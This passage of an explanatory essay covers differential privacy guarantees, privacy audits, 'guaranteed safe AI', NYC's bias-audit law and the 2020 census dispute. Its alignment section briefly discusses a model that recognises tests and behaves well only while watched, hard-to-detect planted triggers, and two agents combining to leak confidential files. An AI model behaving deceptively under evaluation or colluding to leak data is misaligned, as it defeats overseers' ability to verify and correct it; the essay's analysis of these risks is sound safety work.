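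VaultGemma has an ε of at most 2, so adding or removing one training sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e², about 7.4. A second parameter, δ, allows for exceptions with a probability of about one in nine billion. When Google prompted the model with 50 tokens from a training document, it detected no tendency for the model to continue with the document's next 50.

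Google compares VaultGemma's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, VaultGemma scores about 11%, against 40% for Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size. On PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects, the scores are much closer, at 68% and 74%. This makes sense, because a model that must learn very little from any one sequence will do poorly on facts that few sequences contain.

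A secret that appears in many sequences has much weaker protection. Because ε adds up across a group, ten sequences containing the same phone number have a combined ε of 20, which allows their presence to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^20, or about 485 million. This is a worst case, and the model may still not reveal the number, but the guarantee gives little assurance that it won't. Google's guarantee applies to each sequence rather than each person, so someone whose details appear all over the web gets far less protection than someone mentioned once.

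A privacy proof also applies only if the code does what the proof assumes. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) tested a program for training image classifiers whose developers claimed an ε of 0.21. They trained 100,000 models on a standard set of handwritten digits and another 100,000 on the same set plus one extra image, then tried to tell which models had seen the extra image. Their method wrongly flagged 0.174% of the models that had not seen it. At that error rate, an ε of 0.21 would allow the method to correctly flag at most about 0.22% of the models that had seen the image, but it flagged 4.9%. They concluded with 99.99999999% confidence that the program did not meet its claimed guarantee, and put the true ε above 2.79.

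Nobody could train 200,000 large language models for such a test. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes a test that needs only one model because it inserts many test examples at once, though the resulting bound is usually looser. Either kind of test can refute a guarantee but cannot establish one, so developers also need the proof. The testers could refute the claim so decisively only because the developers had committed to a specific number.

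### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe AI", an approach that uses three parts to provide guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, that anyone can check. Dwork did not co-author the paper.

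For an insulin pump, for example, the world model would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise. The specification might cap the yearly probability of a dangerous low, and the verifier would check a proof that the pump's software respects the cap. If the world model underestimates the effect of exercise, the patient can still collapse even though the proof is flawless. The proposal therefore requires the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. Under the proposal, society should ideally settle the acceptable level of risk by collective deliberation, much as Dwork leaves the choice of ε to society.

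The authors compare today's AI with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports investing in theory, but bridge builders could rely on physics that does not change when someone tests a bridge.

ARIA, a British public research funder where Dalrymple worked, backed a related programme, Safeguarded AI, with £59 million. The approach has not yet replaced experiments at the leading companies, and Anthropic's case of August 2026 still rests on graded judgements of likelihood. Proofs about ordinary software have advanced faster. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries.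 This leaves choosing the specification as the harder part.

### Testing the analogy with alignment

Dwork has proposed no alignment programme, so any comparison between her definitions and a guarantee of alignment is an inference from her work.

Dwork's method requires a harm that can be defined. Some harms from AI agents qualify, such as sending a file from a protected folder to an outside address. Others are hard to define. Suppose an AI system uses a convincing but false argument to persuade its owner to hand over control of a company. Every signature is genuine, so the transfer would not violate a specification that protects property rights. A specification that prohibited it would have to distinguish manipulation from legitimate persuasion. Similarly, a specification for an AI system in a biology laboratory would have to block dangerous experiments without blocking research on defences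 against the same diseases. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm and causation are hard to formalise, though they point to existing attempts. Privacy researchers found their first goal impossible and settled for a narrower one, but it is not obvious what the equivalent would be for manipulation.

A proof also needs a tractable description of the system's behaviour. Differential privacy has an unusual advantage here, because its proofs concern noise that the curator chooses and require no model of the outside world. A language model's parameters are also known exactly, but its behaviour is still hard to bound. One standard method tracks the range of values that each step of a calculation can produce. If x lies between 0 and 1, the simplest version of this method gives x − x a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0, because it treats the two occurrences of x as if they could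 vary independently. Over billions of operations, such errors can make the final bound useless.

Better methods keep track of some of these connections. Some supporters of guaranteed safe AI would avoid the problem by having the large model write a small program, together with a proof that the program is safe, and letting only the program act. This seems workable for a pump or a power grid, but much less so for a general assistant, because people want one for tasks that nobody has specified. Google could prove something about VaultGemma without understanding the finished network because the guarantee concerns the influence of each sequence on training. That does not solve the problem either, because "pursues the goals its makers intend" has no comparable definition in terms of the training procedure.

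In Dwork's privacy work, the adversary reads the outputs of an honest procedure, but an AI agent under examination may itself be the adversary. Her work on fairness has a precedent for this, since it treats the company that builds a classifier as a possible adversary. The possibility that a model is an adversary also strengthens the case for proofs. A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over, but its behaviour during the test cannot make a false theorem about it true. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention a related weakness of testing, which is that someone could plant a trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect in a model.

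A formal proof covers only what the specification and world model include. A capable system searching for a way to reach its goal may find an effect that its makers left out. If people also ask that system to draft its own specification, they let a potential adversary help define success.

A safety guarantee would also have to hold when agents interact. Differential privacy has a simple rule for adding up the privacy losses of combined analyses, but Dwork and Ilvento showed that classifiers that are each fair can form an unfair system. Safety seems closer to fairness in this respect. Imagine one agent that may read confidential files but cannot send email, and another that may send email but cannot read the files. Each meets its own specification, but the first can pass a summary of the files to the second, which can email it to a competitor. In 1988 Daryl McCullough showed that two components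 could each satisfy a plausible definition of secrecy but violate it once connected, and he proposed a stricter definition that still holds after connection. A similar fix may be possible for AI agents when the property concerns the flow of information. It seems harder to find one for a guarantee that depends on a world model, because each new agent changes the world that the model describes.

Cryptographers have further reason for caution, because even their much simpler definitions and proofs have often turned out wrong. In 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in the security proof of OAEP, a widely adopted encryption method from 1994. Other researchers soon supplied a sound proof for its main use. OCB2, a 2004 method for encrypting and authenticating messages, also had a security proof and became an international standard. But in 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed how to forge messages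 under it, and further work showed how to decrypt messages encrypted with it. Differential privacy has had similar failures. Lyu, Su and Li (2017), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, found that several published versions of a standard method, closely related to the one inside Thresholdout, were less private than claimed.

The reply is that people found these errors because the claims were explicit. Shoup could point to the faulty step, and the designers of OCB2 had stated exactly what an attacker should be unable to do. Nobody can refute a vague claim such as "very unlikely" in that way. Computer-checked proofs also remove most mistakes in the reasoning, but they don't correct a poor choice of definition. The reply is a good argument for writing definitions down, but a weaker one for relying on them early, since the flaw in OCB2 went unnoticed for 14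 years.

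## Audits, guarantees and the US census

Governments have to decide how companies and agencies may use AI long before anyone can prove much about it. Dwork's proposals for this rely more on institutions than on mathematics. In *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), she and Martha Minow, a law professor at Harvard, call for independent audits, government regulation, a role for the people whom algorithms affect, and ways to correct mistakes.

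They do not present proofs as a replacement for audits. A developer can prove that an algorithm came from applying a certain technique to certain data, but nobody has a proof that its prediction about a new person is right. They also expect little from publishing the algorithm. Dwork wants "sunshine" for the similarity metric because people can read it and dispute it, but the features that machine learning builds from data rarely mean anything even to an expert auditor.

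Dwork and Minow also acknowledge that participation has limits. In one experiment, letting people give feedback to an algorithmic system lowered their trust in it, perhaps because they saw how often it was wrong. Lower trust seems a good result if the system was inaccurate. A right to appeal to a human does not help people who do not know that an algorithm has scored them.

Some designers object that reviewing decisions and correcting mistakes would cost too much at their scale. Dwork and Minow reply that such designers "are scaling irresponsibly", and that spending on redress should match the risk of error and bias. In May 2026, Dwork said that the choice between responsible and irresponsible scaling of AI belongs to governance, regulation and democracy, according to *Professor Cynthia Dwork’s Acceptance Remarks*, a summary by the Michael Dukakis Institute.

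### An audit law in practice

An auditor usually examines a system already in use, at intervals, and compares its record with a rule. Like an evaluation, an audit examines the real system but covers only the cases on record. A formal guarantee is a proof, ideally completed before the first release, that the system's design meets a definition on every possible input. The value of an audit or a guarantee depends on the rule or definition it uses.

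New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, shows how weak that standard can be. Employers that use automated tools to screen candidates must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If 25% of men and 20% of women get through, the ratio for women is 0.8. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city set no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it publishes the figure. Even a ratio of 1 would not show that the tool picks the right people from each group.

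For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, so an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

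The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city had received only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because candidates may not know that a tool has assessed them.

Regulators can ask for more than this. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models itself, with access to the source code if necessary. But a mathematical definition would not have fixed Local Law 144, because an employer that can decide a rule does not apply to it can avoid a requirement to provide a proof as easily as a requirement to have an audit.

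### How a guarantee enters regulation

A regulator checking a claim of differential privacy needs to know more than ε, the number that limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, published in 2025 by the US standards agency NIST, arranges the questions as a pyramid. The value of ε and the unit of protection are at the top, the correctness of the algorithms and code is in the middle, and security and how the organisation collects its data are at the base.

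The unit of privacy matters here, as it did for VaultGemma. If a phone company promises an ε of 1 for each location report, a customer who sends 100 reports has a worst-case ε of 100. NIST's guidance is voluntary and does not set the ε a company should use. It is useful to a regulator because it turns an advertisement into a claim that an auditor can refute, as Tramèr and colleagues refuted the claimed ε of 0.21.

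Someone still has to choose ε, and when Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan interviewed people who had used differential privacy for *Differential Privacy in Practice: Expose Your Epsilons!* (2019), they found no agreement on how to do so. They proposed a public registry where organisations would disclose their values and the reasoning behind them. By 2025, Priyanka Nanayakkara, Elena Ghazi and Salil Vadhan had built a working version with entries for 21 real deployments. The 16 practitioners who tried it were enthusiastic but worried about the effort and risk of making their own choices public. No general rule requires organisations to disclose their choices, and a voluntary registry will probably attract those with the least to hide.

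### From reconstruction to the 2020 census

The US Census Bureau chose its ε in public, and the choice was contentious. Federal law forbids the Bureau to publish data that identify a person. In 2010 it protected small areas mainly by swapping some households' records with those of similar households elsewhere. It then published billions of statistics, and its own researchers later tested whether an attacker could reconstruct individual records from them.

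The method treats each table as a set of equations. If separate tables give the ages, sexes and races of a block's three residents in various combinations, often only one set of three people fits them all. In *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) applied the method to 34 published tables. With ages grouped into 38 bands, an attacker could verify that the reconstruction matched the Bureau's records perfectly in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people.

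Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, demographers at the University of Minnesota, objected to the Bureau's earlier reports of this work. By their calculation, chance alone would produce most of the reported matches. This was a fair criticism, since the reported result had no baseline. The 2023 paper answers much of it by examining people whose race or ethnicity differs from the most common one in their block, because guessing the most common one would be wrong for all of them. For 3.4 million such people, the attacker could infer race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy.

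John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, led the move to differential privacy for the 2020 census. For the data that states use to draw voting districts, the Bureau set ε at 19.61 (17.14 for people plus 2.47 for housing units), with an allowance of one in ten billion for exceptions. It had used an ε of 12.2 in test data published in April 2021, but raised it after users complained about accuracy. The increase loosened the worst-case limit by a factor of about 1,650.

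Taken literally, an ε of 19.61 guarantees very little. One person's answers could make some result about 330 million times more likely, so an adversary who started with odds of one in a million could end up more than 99% sure. Dwork had in mind far smaller values of 0.01 or 0.1. However, 19.61 is the total for a huge number of statistics. If a curator divided it equally among 100 counts, each would get an ε of about 0.2 and a typical error of about seven people. The Bureau used a different kind of noise and divided ε unevenly, but small counts are still noisy despite the large total ε.

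The guarantee also doesn't cover some figures that the Bureau published exactly, including each state's total population. Abowd and colleagues report an experiment in which the 2020 method defended against reconstruction attacks. At this ε, that experiment is better evidence of protection than the theorem. The theorem does limit total privacy loss, and swapping never had such a limit.

### Complaints about accuracy

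Random noise can make a count negative, and the Bureau adjusted its figures to prevent this, which introduces bias. Suppose a block has no residents of some group and the noise is equally likely to be +3 or −3. The noisy count averages zero, but if the Bureau replaces −3 with 0, the average becomes 1.5. Totals for larger areas must still add up, so if the adjustment adds people in one place, it has to remove them from another.

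Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting*, found that the April test data undercounted people in racially and politically mixed precincts. Santos-Lozada, Howard and Verdery (2020) had used an earlier test version to calculate death rates, and found larger distortions for minorities than for white people. Aloni Cohen, Moon Duchin and colleagues, however, found using reconstructed data for Texas that the noise did not prevent mapmakers from drawing districts of nearly equal population or detecting racially polarised voting. These findings are compatible because errors in small blocks largely cancel when a mapmaker combines thousands of blocks, but not when a researcher studies a small group in a rural county.

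Alabama sued to stop the new method and later dropped the case. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) notes that states across the country drew their maps from the noisy data.

In *Differential Perspectives* (2022), danah boyd and Jayshree Sarathy argue that the dispute was about trust and legitimacy as well as error. Many users had treated census figures as plain facts, although earlier censuses also missed people, filled in absent answers and swapped records. Differential privacy made the uncertainty explicit, which threatened the belief in exact counts that gave the census much of its authority. On their account, better mathematics or clearer leaflets could not have ended the dispute. This seems to explain the anger, but demographers whose calculated death rates were distorted also had a technical complaint.

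### The ban on noise

On June 4, 2026, the Secretary of Commerce banned noise infusion from the statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (DAO 216-26, 2026) makes accurate and objective information "a primary objective". The agencies must prefer coarsening, which means publishing less detail by rounding, grouping or giving ranges, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban includes swapping and synthetic data, so the Bureau can't return to its 2010 method either.

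A Department spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in its statistics, but did not answer when asked for examples. The best argument for the order is about honesty. The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce’s Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026) explains that coarsening a figure leaves it true but less detailed, whereas adding noise alters its value. Brookings's *What’s the noise?* reports that supporters find the older methods more transparent and easier to understand. Even Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist whose blog carried Dwork's reply to the order, concedes that differential privacy can produce absurd results, such as a few dozen residents on Liberty Island.

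Accuracy is a weaker argument for differential privacy. Rounding a count to the nearest ten gives a typical error of about 2.9, while Laplace noise at an ε of ln 3 gives about 1.3 for a single count. The noise grows as the curator answers more questions, so rounding will sometimes be more accurate. A department that cared only about accuracy would set a limit on error and let its statisticians choose the method.

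### Four businesses and five totals

In *An American privacy emergency*, Dwork and six colleagues, including Abowd and Sarathy, argue that coarsening can destroy the detail and still expose the data. They extend an example by Nathan Goldschlag, in which a county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned. Publishing any company's staff numbers would break the law, so the Bureau publishes only totals that combine two companies.

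The post gives the equations without figures. Suppose the true numbers of employees are as follows:

| | Brewery | Bottler | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Bend | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| South Bend | 26 | 18 | 44 |
| Published total | 66 | 30 | |

The Bureau also publishes a fifth total, 58 employees for the two publicly owned companies. No single total reveals a company's number, but an outsider can combine them. Adding the brewery total to the public total gives 66 + 58 = 124, which counts the North Bend brewery twice and the South Bend brewery and bottler once each. Subtracting South Bend's total of 44 leaves 80, which is twice the North Bend brewery's number, so that brewery has 40 employees. The other three numbers follow by subtraction. Without the public total, an outsider could only work out that the North Bend brewery had between 23 and 51 employees.

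Dwork and colleagues go too far when they conclude that "without noise infusion, confidentiality is destroyed by elementary calculations." The order permits rounding, and if the Bureau rounded all five totals to the nearest ten, an outsider could narrow the brewery's figure only to between 38 and 46. The Bureau could also withhold the public total. But it would have no general way to calculate how much the next table will reveal.

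Adding noise does not make these five totals publishable either. If the Bureau wanted to hide a difference of ten employees at any one company, at an ε of ln 3, the standard method would give each total a typical error of about 39, because some companies appear in three of the totals. That error is too large for totals between 30 and 66 to be useful, but it would hardly matter in a total of 5,000. Differential privacy lets the Bureau work this out before it publishes, and allocate accuracy to totals large enough to remain useful with the noise added.

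### Who gets to choose

The Data Foundation, which takes no position on the order, says accountable officials should decide how much accuracy to give up for how much confidentiality, since that is a question of values, while statisticians should decide which method achieves that balance with the least damage. It reads the order mainly as a legitimate choice to put accuracy first, though it admits that the boundary between the two decisions is unclear. But the order sets no target for accuracy or confidentiality. The order rules out a class of methods regardless of how well they perform, which looks much more like the statisticians' decision.

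Dwork and colleagues say that political interest drove the order. They quote the Center for Renewing America, founded by the White House budget director Russell Vought, which complained that differential privacy would make it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" even if the census asked about citizenship. The quotation is alarming because the law forbids publishing individuals' status, but it doesn't prove the Department's motive, only that of one outside supporter. *Counted* (Hardy 2026) reports that the budget office has been reviewing a citizenship question for 2030.

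Dwork's theorem could not have prevented the order. It proves what a given ε guarantees, but the Bureau had to settle on an ε of 19.61 by negotiating with its users, and a cabinet secretary could then reject the definition altogether without finding an error in it.

### Effects and legal position

The order's first visible effect was a delay to the one-year results of the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large annual survey of households. In September the Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, wrote that the order had directly caused the delay, which was then indefinite. The Census Bureau (2026) later scheduled the results for October 29. On December 4 it said it was working towards releasing the survey's five-year estimates in January 2027.

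Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, reports that Census leaders have said they are not discontinuing any products. However, a product can continue with much less data in it. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) points to Kansas, where 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants and even county figures may be hard to publish. Abowd expects that most political mapmakers would find coarsened redistricting data unusable. The BEA, by contrast, had been ready to adopt noise infusion but says that the aggregation and rounding it now uses let it publish more data while protecting companies.

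No lawsuit against the order was known by early December 2026. Statutes override the order where they conflict with it, so the confidentiality law still binds the Bureau, and a court might have to decide whether coarsened tables satisfy that law. A separate case about the 2020 census will not settle the question. America First Legal, a conservative law group, challenged differential privacy in 2025 on behalf of Republican students in Florida and others. The court dismissed the suit as too late, according to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026). The plaintiffs then dropped differential privacy from their complaint, as the Alliance for Retired Americans (2026), which had joined the defence, noted. The court dismissed the new version in July in its *Opinion & Order* (2026), and the students appealed to the Supreme Court in August with a *Jurisdictional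 Statement* (2026).

The Bureau plans to publish a trial version of its 2030 data for comment in mid-2027 and to move the American Community Survey fully to the permitted methods by 2029. A new administration could revoke the order before the 2030 census, but by then the Bureau will have spent years designing a system without noise.
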